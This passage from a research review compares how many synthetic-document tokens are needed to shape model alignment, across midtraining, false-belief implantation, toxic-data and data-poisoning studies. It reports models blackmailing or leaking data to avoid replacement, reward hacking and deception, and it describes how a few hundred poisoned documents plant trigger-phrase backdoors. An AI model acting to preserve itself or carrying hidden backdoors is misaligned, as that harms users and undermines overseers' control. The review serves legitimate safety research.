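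Another commenter doubted that the timing would work, because a model would have to either understand its situation during pretraining, which seems unlikely, or remember the documents in detail later. By then it would have seen synthetic text written for many other purposes, and would have no obvious reason to single these documents out. The writer replied that alignment documents misrepresent the world, unlike documents that teach skills.

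That depends on the format. Many of the documents describe openly hypothetical cases, but one sample is a news report, datelined San Francisco, July 2025, about an experiment at an invented company, NovaAI Safety Lab. A developer could avoid such formats or use real texts about cooperative AI, although both the commenter and the writer suspect there are too few real texts.

There is better evidence for a less dramatic problem, that a model can accept what synthetic documents claim without the belief having the intended effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is compatible with being aligned. The researchers hoped that a model with this belief could learn to reward hack without becoming misaligned in other ways. The model held the belief even under hostile questioning and in debate, but the documents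 did not prevent the wider misalignment. Prompts used during training that presented the hacking as acceptable largely prevented that misalignment.

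## Document training after pretraining in larger models

Researchers can briefly train an already pretrained model on alignment documents instead of pretraining a new model for every version of an experiment. This lets them use much more capable models, but the documents come after trillions of tokens of other text and make up a tiny share of the total training data.

Four studies from 2026 trained larger models on documents after pretraining. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models, on documents from Tice and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude models on stories and other documents about well-behaved AI. Li, Wichers and colleagues, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used documents about a model spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. *Alignment midtraining for animals* tested whether a few thousand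 documents could make a model more considerate toward animals.

| Study | Document tokens | Documents | Stage share | Whole-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 340 million | 230,000 | 100% | Undisclosed |
| Kutasov and colleagues, first stories | 14 million | Undisclosed | Not stated | Undisclosed |
| Kutasov and colleagues, later stories | about 30 million, plus other documents | about 12,000 | Not stated | Undisclosed |
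| Kutasov and colleagues, large mixture | over 300 million | Undisclosed | Not stated | Undisclosed |
| Li and colleagues | 41 million | Undisclosed | Not stated | about 0.0001% or 0.0002% |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | 5.1 million, in two passes | about 2,500 | apparently 100% | about 0.00003% |

The last two whole-run shares are estimates. Both teams used open models whose developers have published approximate pretraining totals: 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, 36 trillion for Qwen3 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. Where the stage share is not stated, it was probably between 50% and 100%. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) mixed their documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, which they describe as standard practice.

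In the late versions of Tice and colleagues' experiment, the documents made up 0.09% of all the training data, a share hundreds to thousands of times higher than in the last two studies. Both of those studies still found large effects, at least before further training. So documents that come last evidently don't need to make up a fixed share of all a model's training data to have a large effect.

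### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI trained three versions of one pretrained model. It trained the first on 340 million tokens about AI systems that choose the aligned action, trained the second on the same number of tokens about AI systems that choose the misaligned action, and kept the third as a baseline without this training. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three models did about equally well on tests of science and programming.

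On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the model trained on aligned documents did best, followed by the baseline and then the model trained on misaligned documents, as expected. All three models scored much higher than in the original experiment, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are slightly less like the documents.

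The researchers also gave the models seven chat tests, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's model spec, deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The aligned-document model did better on blackmail, and the misaligned-document model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both matched or beat the baseline on every test.

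On agentic tests, where the model takes actions with tools, even this shared advantage disappeared. One set of tests measured covert rule-breaking and deliberate underperformance. Another used impossible coding problems, which a model could pass only by cheating. The aligned documents gave the best result on some of these tests and the worst on another, and the three averages did not differ significantly. On tests that did not resemble the documents, reinforcement learning had a larger effect than either set of documents.

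### Whether 340 million tokens was too few

OpenAI suggests that the dose may have been too small to produce the intended behavior, which is possible. If the model had already trained on 10 trillion tokens, for example, the documents would be 0.0034% of its total training data, about one twenty-sixth of the share in Tice and colleagues' late versions.

But the results do not seem to be explained simply by too few documents. The documents changed the model's answers to similar questions. They also changed its behavior in chat, but documents about good AI and documents about bad AI shifted it in much the same direction. More documents might have strengthened this shared effect without making the two models differ more. The early leveling-off that Tice and colleagues saw in midtraining also supports this interpretation, though only for smaller models and multiple-choice questions.

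The researchers offer other explanations that fit the chat results better. Text about AI misalignment might make the subject more salient to the model, so that it learns better behavior more quickly from reinforcement learning. The documents might also make the model better at recognizing that it is being tested. Either effect could improve results with both aligned and misaligned documents. The experiment had no version trained on 340 million tokens about something else, so some of the shared effect may also have come from the additional training rather than its subject.

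The researchers also consider whether the documents were the wrong kind or came too late. They used only fictional scenarios, and they suggest trying documents about a model spec or demonstrations of a model reasoning about one. Anthropic's experiments used such documents and stories.

The lack of safety training may matter too. Minder and colleagues found that most of the benefit of their reflections appeared only after post-training in the same values. OpenAI's models had no comparable training to connect the documents with the assistant's own behavior, so the negative result applies to documents followed by capability training alone.

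### Stories and a constitution at Anthropic

Kutasov and colleagues were trying to fix a failure in earlier Claude models, which often resorted to blackmail in one test. In that test, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that a man named Kyle plans to shut the agent down and is having an affair, which the models used to blackmail him. The researchers mainly blamed expectations about AI that the models had probably learned from fiction. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude.

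Their first document experiment used 14 million tokens of fiction. A base model wrote the stories after reading Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail or similar temptations. The team trained another base model on the stories, fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts and compared it with a model that had received only the chat transcripts. The stories significantly reduced misalignment on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, although the article gives the size of the reduction only in a plot.

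A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, showed AI characters handling difficult conversations with good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and staying calm. When the researchers added these stories to the earlier documents, misalignment rates were 1.3 to 3 times lower than with the earlier documents alone.

The largest improvements came from combining stories with many other kinds of text about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a dataset of this kind, which the article describes only as "large". The article's appendix describes a mixture of over 300 million tokens that lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate kept falling as the dataset grew to 350 million tokens.

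If the synthetic documents made up the same fraction of the stage each time, stage share was constant and can't explain this trend. The count grew, and so did their share of the whole run, though that share remained very small.

The type of text may also have changed. The researchers plotted models' performance on questions about the constitution against their blackmail rates, with colors for the number of document tokens. They note that the smaller datasets had a slightly different mix of documents and were not random samples of the larger ones. They don't expect this to have a noticeable effect. But adding a particular kind of story had made a sizable difference in their own experiments, so some of the apparent benefit of larger datasets could come from their content. (The next studies to vary the amount more systematically used between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens.)

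The benefit of the documents also survived reinforcement learning, unlike in the OpenAI experiment. Anthropic prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them with constitution documents, and then trained them all in environments that reward harmless behavior. The versions with documents kept their advantage. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of behavior that the documents described, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems.

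### When 3 million tokens matched 85 million

The same article has stronger evidence that content can matter more than amount, but it comes from chat data. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios much like their tests, in which an AI could reach its goal through unethical means. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant resists the temptation. They also wrote a quite different dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. These are the average misalignment rates on three tests:

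| Additional chat data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary replies | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, improved replies | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, improved replies | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the improved replies, the team temporarily instructed the assistant to think about ethics and openness. The assistant then explained its values instead of merely ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. These replies lowered the rate from 15% to 3% with about the same number of tokens. Using almost three times as much of the improved data lowered it only from 3% to 1%.

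The advice dataset achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth as many tokens, even though it was less similar to the tests. The quality of the answers also mattered. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no additional data. A test with 3 million tokens of a weaker version would therefore have made the dataset seem too small, when the problem was the quality of the answers.

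The comparison shows that token count is a poor measure of dose when the data varies in quality. It doesn't isolate which feature of the advice data mattered, because the topics, the format and the way the answers were written all differed from the test-like scenarios. It also involved fine-tuning a finished assistant on conversations, so it doesn't show how many tokens of documents would be enough. The three lowest rates were close to zero, where further improvements are hard to measure.

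On a broader assessment of misaligned behavior, the 3-million-token dataset did better than both sizes of the dataset that resembled the test. Training on more scenarios like the test mostly improved results on the test itself.

### A fixed set of documents and more fine-tuning

Anthropic's documents were meant to affect behavior in general, while Li and colleagues designed theirs to influence what a model learns from later fine-tuning. They argue that examples of good behavior are often ambiguous. When an assistant declines a harmful request, for instance, more than one principle could explain the refusal, and a model trained on that example may apply the wrong one in a new situation.

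In one example, two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model were trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. The first copy's documents attributed them to a preference for affordable things, and the second's to a preference for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations in which an assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

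The main experiment used Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two post-trained models with 32 billion parameters each. The team wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then on short conversations consistent with it. In the test, the model manages a company's email, receives information that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

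| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

These misalignment rates are averages over four training runs. Neither the documents nor the conversations came close to the combined result on their own.

The researchers then increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. Models with the documents did better than models without them at every size. On Qwen2.5, they reached the same misalignment rate with about 40 times fewer conversations. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written-out reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. With written-out reasoning, the models without documents eventually caught up, and both had misalignment rates close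 to zero. The team suggests that the documents may add little when developers do a lot of training on reasoning, but the test was too easy by then to tell. Each of these comparisons used only one training run.

Fine-tuning data grew 64-fold, so the documents became a much smaller share of the alignment training, but they remained useful until scores reached the test's limit. The article reports results for only one amount of document data, 41 million tokens. That was enough for a large effect on these models, but the results don't show whether 4 million tokens would have worked as well or 400 million better.

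One experiment compared different documents in equal amounts. The researchers wrote three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed subrules. With only the rules, Qwen2.5 misused its own policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. This fell to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6% with only the rules, 2% with subrules and 0% with reasons. The number of tokens was the same for all three specs, in both the documents and the conversations, so neither count nor share can explain the differences.

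An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried the method on Gemini 3 Flash, a large commercial model. For many weeks, training on documents brought no benefit and often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the values in the documents but didn't reliably act on them in conversation. The team eventually improved results on most of its safety tests. It credits much of this to more careful writing and editing, but it didn't test each change separately and gave no token counts. These difficulties suggest that a number of tokens that works in one experiment may not work as well in another.

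### When later training points the other way

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuning data supported the values in the documents. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a small part of the fine-tuning data doesn't. In their fictional setting, an AI dispatcher chooses crews for trading ships by either a charter's rules or the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price lead to the same choice.

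When the two approaches conflicted in the test, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favor the cheaper crew over the one the charter required. The rate fell to 13%. The paper lists the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, but either is thousands of times smaller than the document data. In ordinary chat, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before.

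This is a simple task, and the conflicting examples showed exactly the behavior that the test measured. A few examples that settle an ambiguous choice may well carry more information than many documents. The result still shows that comparing doses by token count can be misleading when one dose is background reading and the other is direct demonstrations. In another experiment, the researchers replaced documents that demonstrated certain rules with the same number of tokens of general description, and the benefit for those rules shrank.

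Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task, using a different model. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents' advantage was only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after supervised fine-tuning. This supports OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning can largely override what a model learns from documents, even if it doesn't directly reward the opposite behavior.

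### Three thousand documents about animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* used the least data. The documents were memos, research abstracts, news stories and similar texts in which concern for animals leads to good results. Many also stated that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other creatures. The total given in the paper varies from 2,500 to 3,000 documents. The training run covered 5.12 million tokens in two passes, which implies about 2.6 million unique tokens.

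The researchers compared this with training the same model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct, on questions about animals with compassionate answers. They tested both versions on 26 questions about matters such as pesticides, urban foxes and an invented deep-sea species. Another language model graded the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they considered the animals' interests and suggested less harmful options. The team then gave both versions ordinary instruction training that had nothing to do with animals:

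| Unrelated training samples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The two datasets in Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) had about the same number of examples but very different numbers of tokens, although their summary for a general audience describes the datasets as equivalent in quantity. The documents were much longer, and the question-and-answer model was trained to predict only the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. By the paper's count, training covered 5.12 million relevant tokens for the documents and 0.19 million for the question-and-answer version, a 27-fold difference. The smaller figure matches a single pass through the answers, so the true ratio could be closer to 14 if that model also made two passes.

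The paper acknowledges this problem and doesn't attribute the whole difference to the format. Kutasov and colleagues made a fairer comparison by converting their constitution documents into questions and answers with the same information. The documents taught facts about the constitution better, but the difference was less clear on open-ended questions about values.

The advantage of the animal documents faded quickly, but the table makes the loss look more complete than it was. Most of the fall came in the first 2,500 samples. After that, both versions improved, but the question-and-answer version improved more, which closed the gap. The authors suspect that its original training data had an unusual structure, and that ordinary conversations helped it answer the test questions better.

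A second experiment used a better control, a model trained on documents from the same kind of template but about urban density. After 5,000 unrelated samples, the model with animal documents scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%. The animal documents therefore still had an effect, even though they no longer had an advantage over the questions and answers.

Even so, 5,000 short samples are very little compared with normal post-training, and Tice and colleagues' late versions kept much of their advantage through about 4 billion tokens of it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that the order of training explains the difference, because its main comparison added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues added them to base models. The amount of data may also explain it, since Tice and colleagues' late versions had about 100 times as many synthetic tokens.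 The two studies also used different tests and trained different values.

The model that wrote the documents also mattered when their number was fixed. The team used one template to generate 1,000 documents with each of three language models. Training on the documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

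In an appendix, they argue that small experiments like theirs are relevant to much larger models because the number of examples needed to teach a behavior may not grow with model size. They base this on Souly and colleagues' work on malicious documents, but concede that a general value such as compassion might need more examples than the simple response in that study. Their experiments don't test the argument, because all of them used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

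## Studies that trained on increasing amounts of data

Most alignment experiments in pretraining have compared one amount of intervention data with none. A few teams have trained a series of models on increasing amounts, which can show how little data is enough to have an effect and whether adding more keeps helping. But a larger amount usually means more unique documents, more training steps and often a larger share of the training data, so interpreting the results depends on knowing what each team held constant.

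### Documents that confine bad behavior to a special mode

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien and colleagues addressed a common problem in post-training, where the same data can teach a model something useful and something harmful. Their documents describe a special mode, marked by a new token with no earlier meaning, in which AI systems that otherwise behave well give dangerous advice, deceive people or help malicious users. In one document, an assistant in this mode plays down the symptoms of a heart attack, and a researcher notes that it would normally tell the user to contact emergency services.

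The team trained the 120-billion-parameter base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on these documents and then on 200,000 ordinary conversations. They next trained it on about 18,000 conversations in which the assistant gives harmful medical, financial or sports advice, each with a system prompt that puts it in the special mode. Finally, they tested the model without that prompt. If the documents work, the model treats the bad advice as part of the mode and doesn't give it elsewhere.

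The familiar test asks for the same three kinds of advice. Six unfamiliar tests cover other misbehavior, such as deception, complying with forbidden requests and stating harmful goals. For the series, the team generated another 1.5 billion tokens of documents, pooled them with the original ones, and trained nine models on subsets of 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens:

| Document tokens | Misalignment, familiar test | Misalignment, unfamiliar tests |
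|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| 10 million | little changed | little changed |
| 300 million | 26% | 19% |
| 300 million, main model (trained separately) | 21% | 17% |
| 1.8 billion | 38% | 26% |

All the models trained on at least 100 million tokens of documents did much better than the one trained without them. The rates on the familiar and unfamiliar tests were both lowest at 300 million tokens. On the unfamiliar tests, the rate stayed about the same up to 750 million and then rose. At 1.8 billion, the documents had lost about half of their benefit on the familiar test and a third on the unfamiliar ones.

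Some of this rise could be chance. The team seems to have midtrained one model per size, and its error bars cover only five versions of the harmful advice in different writing styles. The two models with 300 million tokens give a rough idea of the variation between runs. They differ by 5 points on the familiar test and 2 on the unfamiliar ones, while scores rose by 12 and 7 points between 300 million and 1.8 billion tokens. The rise is larger than that variation, but two runs are too few to estimate the variation well.

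Reinforcement learning gave more erratic results. O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models trained on 10 million, 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion document tokens for giving harmful advice in the special mode. The 300-million-token model then misbehaved outside the mode far more than the main model, which had trained on the same amount. They conclude that corpus size doesn't determine whether misbehavior stays within the mode after reinforcement learning, and that chance in midtraining plays a part.

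They suggest that the reversal may come from "negation neglect", models' difficulty learning negated or conditional statements from documents. Each document contains an example of bad behavior and a condition that limits it to the special mode, and with enough documents the examples may start to outweigh the condition. Baines and colleagues cite the same problem as a limit on what synthetic documents can teach.

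The team didn't test this explanation. One way to do so would be to measure how often the 1.8-billion-token model is misaligned before it trains on harmful advice. The main model was almost never misaligned at that point (0% on the familiar test and 2% on the others). A clearly higher rate with more documents would suggest that the examples had taught the behavior directly.

### Whether the documents' share changed

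The series says something different about share depending on how much other text the team mixed in. In the main runs, the documents made up half of the midtraining data, and the rest was text about formal logic that the model had already seen in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues exempt the series from this description without saying how much ordinary text it used. They say only that they kept all other settings fixed. There are three plausible readings:

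| Ordinary text mixed in | Share at 10 million | Share at 300 million | Share at 1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the documents | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always 300 million tokens | 3% | 50% | 86% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the first or third is right, stage share was constant and can't explain either the improvement or the reversal. If the second is right, share and count rose together. If the first is right, repetition by itself could also have caused the reversal, because the formal-logic collection has only about 128 million tokens and the largest model would have trained on it about 14 times.

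Under any interpretation, the count, the number of unique documents and the number of training steps all increased. The main experiments partly isolate the effect of unique documents. The collections on risky advice, rogue behavior and misuse had 80 to 90 million tokens each, so training on only one of them used each document more than three times to reach 300 million tokens, while training on all three used most documents about once. The count and share were the same in each case, but after reinforcement learning, only training on the combined collection had kept misbehavior inside the mode in every run. The combined collection had more unique text and covered more topics, and either could be the reason.

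The best amount may also be specific to this model. The same recipe was ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model, and on a 550-billion-parameter one it clearly helped only on the unfamiliar tests. The recipe also isn't obviously worth the effort, because telling the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, without using any documents, worked better on the familiar test and about as well on the unfamiliar ones.

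### How many documents it takes to implant a belief

Two other studies varied the number of documents about false facts. Both measured beliefs rather than values, and Slocum and colleagues note that safety applications may require implanting values, which they didn't study. But belief in facts is easier to measure, and these studies separate some of the quantities that rose together in the previous study.

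Slocum and colleagues normally trained on 40,000 documents for each false fact, but also tried 500, 2,000 and 10,000. At about 500 tokens per document, these amounts range from 250,000 to 20 million tokens. Beliefs usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, 10,000 documents were enough to produce strong belief on direct questions. For claims that contradict basic knowledge, belief continued to increase with more documents. If the team used its standard mixture of one web page for every document, the documents' share of the training stage stayed at 50% while their count, the number of unique documents and the number of training steps all grew.

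Another set of runs kept the number of training steps fixed and varied the number of unique documents, so models with fewer documents saw each one more often. For plausible claims, the team could use far fewer unique documents without weakening the belief, so the total amount of training on the fact seems to matter more than the number of different documents. Repetition worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. Belief in one such claim fell from 80% to 50% when the team used 2,000 documents, each seen about 20 times, instead of 40,000.

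Variety matters more when a model has to apply a fact than when it only has to state it. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. Greater variety hardly changed answers to direct questions, but it substantially improved results on tasks and estimates where the fact mattered only indirectly. A study using only direct questions could therefore make repetition look better than it is.

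The amount of data needed also depends on how the model is trained. Slocum and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. When they made that set as small as possible, one pass over 40,000 documents worked much less well, but ten passes restored strong belief.

In one comparison, the researchers held the number of documents at 8,000 and added more web text, which lowered the documents' share of the training data. The models still believed the implanted fact. This is unlikely to be because 8,000 documents were more than enough, since cutting the number from 40,000 to 8,000 had already weakened belief. The extra web text did reduce the fact's influence on the models' internal activity when they read unrelated text. In this experiment, count seems to have determined how strongly the models believed the fact, while share affected how much it influenced their processing of unrelated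 text. The evidence is limited, because the team gives the results only in a plot and appears to have used a model with just 1.7 billion parameters.

### Documents per fact

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to teach a more general habit. They wanted a model to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about 40 false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document. For the test, they put 80 new false facts in the tag:

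| Documents per fact | Total documents | Model acts on the new fact | Acts on it without citing the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 40 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 400 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 57% | 32% |

(The text of the paper gives 8% as the result for one document per fact, but in its table that is the score of the original model.)

These figures show how quickly the general habit forms. They don't show how many documents it takes to implant a particular fact, because the test facts did not appear in any document. In the last column, the first 40 documents produced more than half of the total gain, and the last 16,000 added 4 points. The training data consisted entirely of documents, so stage share was 100% each time, while the count and the number of unique documents rose together.

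Adding new facts helped more than adding documents about the same ones. In a separate series with 100 documents per fact, the original model acted on new facts as its own knowledge 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000 facts. The 100-fact model trained on 10,000 documents, half as many as the largest 40-fact model, but scored about twice as high. This comparison is rough because the two series used different test facts and perhaps different training mixtures.

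### Rising shares of toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about 1 billion parameters from scratch on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models at each share.

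Because the clean text was constant, a bad result could not come from having less of it. But the count and share of toxic text rose together, and the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with more toxic text also trained for longer. (The extra 5.6 billion tokens are only 22% of the largest total, so the stated shares seem to be approximate.)

The base models generally became more toxic as the share of toxic text rose. The researchers then used steering to reduce toxicity, shifting the models' internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text. This worked best on the models trained with 10% toxic text. On one set of prompts, weak steering lowered their toxicity score from 49.5 to 16.3 out of 100, compared with a fall from 41.4 to 36.3 for the clean models. Above 10%, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean models.

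Two kinds of post-training had their best results at slightly higher shares. These are the toxicity scores on the same prompts after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and instructions, and after training on pairs of better and worse answers:

| Share of toxic text | After fine-tuning | After training on answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
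| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

On a second set of prompts, both methods worked best at 10%, but only very slightly better than at 15%. Fine-tuning had so little effect at any share that the variation between shares is not very informative, but answer pairs produced a large improvement.

Li and colleagues argue that when a model has seen little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with other concepts, which makes toxicity hard to remove cleanly. When they trained a tiny model on artificial sequences, the representation of a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as they added more examples of it. This could explain why some toxic text helps, but it doesn't explain the reversal. Medium and strong steering damaged the prediction of ordinary text more in the 10% models than in the clean ones, although it also removed more toxicity.

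The 10% share corresponds to about 2.2 billion toxic tokens, and the experiment can't show whether the share or the count matters. The researchers describe 10% as the best share for models and datasets of this size, and advise developers to find the best share for their own by experiment.

### Thresholds, plateaus and reversals

Most of these series changed several quantities at once:

| Series | Count | Stage share | Unique documents | Training steps |
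|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-mode documents | Rose | Unclear | Rose | Rose |
| False facts, more documents | Rose | Probably constant | Rose | Rose |
| False facts, fixed steps | Constant | Probably constant | Rose | Constant |
| False facts, more web text | Constant | Fell | Constant | Rose |
| Facts in a tag, more documents per fact | Rose | Constant | Rose | Probably rose |
| Toxic text | Rose | Rose | Probably rose | Rose |

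Two of the series suggest a minimum dose, but at very different numbers of tokens. False facts took hold with 1 to 5 million tokens, while 10 million tokens about the special mode had little effect. One reason may be how often each model's parameters were updated. Slocum and colleagues updated them after every eight documents, or about 4,000 tokens, so 5 million tokens meant about 1,250 updates. O'Brien and colleagues used about a million tokens per update, so their smallest dose filled only about ten updates, or was spread thinly over more if they mixed in a lot of ordinary text. A conditional rule about behavior may also be harder to learn than a fact. Either way, a threshold measured in tokens may not apply to a different training setup.

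Gains often leveled off well before the largest amount of data, as they did early in midtraining for Tice and colleagues' base models. The point where gains level off depends partly on the test. Ten thousand documents were nearly enough to reach it for direct questions about a plausible claim, but not for a claim that contradicts basic knowledge. Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution were still lowering the blackmail rate at 350 million tokens.

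Both clear reversals came from data that contains bad behavior, either examples of harmful AI or toxic forum posts. The harmfulness tags in Safety Pretraining, which also worked best at a middle setting, appeared inside harmful text too. Adding more of such data strengthens the bad example along with the intended lesson. None of these series tested very large amounts of documents that show only good behavior, so it is unclear whether those would eventually make results worse too.

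Reversals also make it risky to test only a few amounts of data. If O'Brien and colleagues had tested only 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens, more data would have seemed better, and they would have missed the amount that worked best.

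## Studies that separate absolute count from share

Research on data poisoning and on factual memory has varied count and share independently, which most alignment experiments have not. The results appear to conflict. Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents had about the same effect in a small corpus as in one 43 times larger. Gu and colleagues found that a model could train on individual facts thousands of times and still not learn them, because the facts made up too little of the corpus.

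### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change a model's behavior. Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model write gibberish, an effect that researchers can measure without post-training the model.

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained separate models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran each setting three times, which produced 72 models.

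The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger increased the perplexity of a model's text. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and an increase of 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 documents, every model ended with an increase above 200, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. Their share of each corpus was tiny and varied widely:

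| Model | Half the usual text | Usual amount | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.007% (6 billion tokens) | 0.0035% (12 billion) | 0.0018% (24 billion) |
| 2 billion | 0.0021% (20 billion) | 0.0011% (40 billion) | 0.0005% (80 billion) |
| 7 billion | – | 0.0003% (140 billion) | – |
| 13 billion | – | 0.00016% (260 billion) | – |

The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each run. Models trained on the same number of these documents were about equally affected, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

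Most of the 43-fold range comes from comparing models of different sizes, so larger models' greater susceptibility could be masking some of the effect of dilution, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining backdoors can survive clean post-training and were stronger in larger models trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

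The 600-million-parameter runs avoid this problem. In the smallest corpus, 100 documents made up 0.0028% of the text and failed to produce the backdoor. In the largest, 250 documents produced it with a share of only 0.0018%, so share alone can't determine whether this backdoor forms. If the effect depends on S/D^β, where S is the number of these documents and D is the size of the corpus, the two runs imply a β below about 0.66. A larger corpus could still dilute the effect of a fixed number of documents a fair amount.

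### Density, placement and later clean text

The team also ran less compute-intensive experiments on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point and trained the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned text made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. At every rate, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, even though a model at a low rate had been trained on far more clean text by the time it reached the same number of poisoned examples.

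Concentration had some effect, in that the model needed more poisoned examples when they filled more of each batch. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and packing the examples into fewer batches gives it fewer updates. Tice and colleagues saw the opposite with aligned documents, where the same 500 million tokens worked better when concentrated in a short final stage.

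The timing of the poisoned data mattered little for learning the backdoor. The team gave Pythia batches of purely poisoned text about 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through pretraining, at the same learning rate. Four batches, or about 4,000 examples, were enough for a strong effect each time. That is many more than the 250 documents in the main experiment, but the two backdoors are too different for a close comparison.

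Later training mattered more. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. A small amount of training directly against the behavior, with German questions answered in English, nearly removed it from Pythia. The number of examples needed to create a behavior can therefore be constant even if the number needed to preserve it varies.

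### The same test in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of dataset sizes at a fixed model size. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples.

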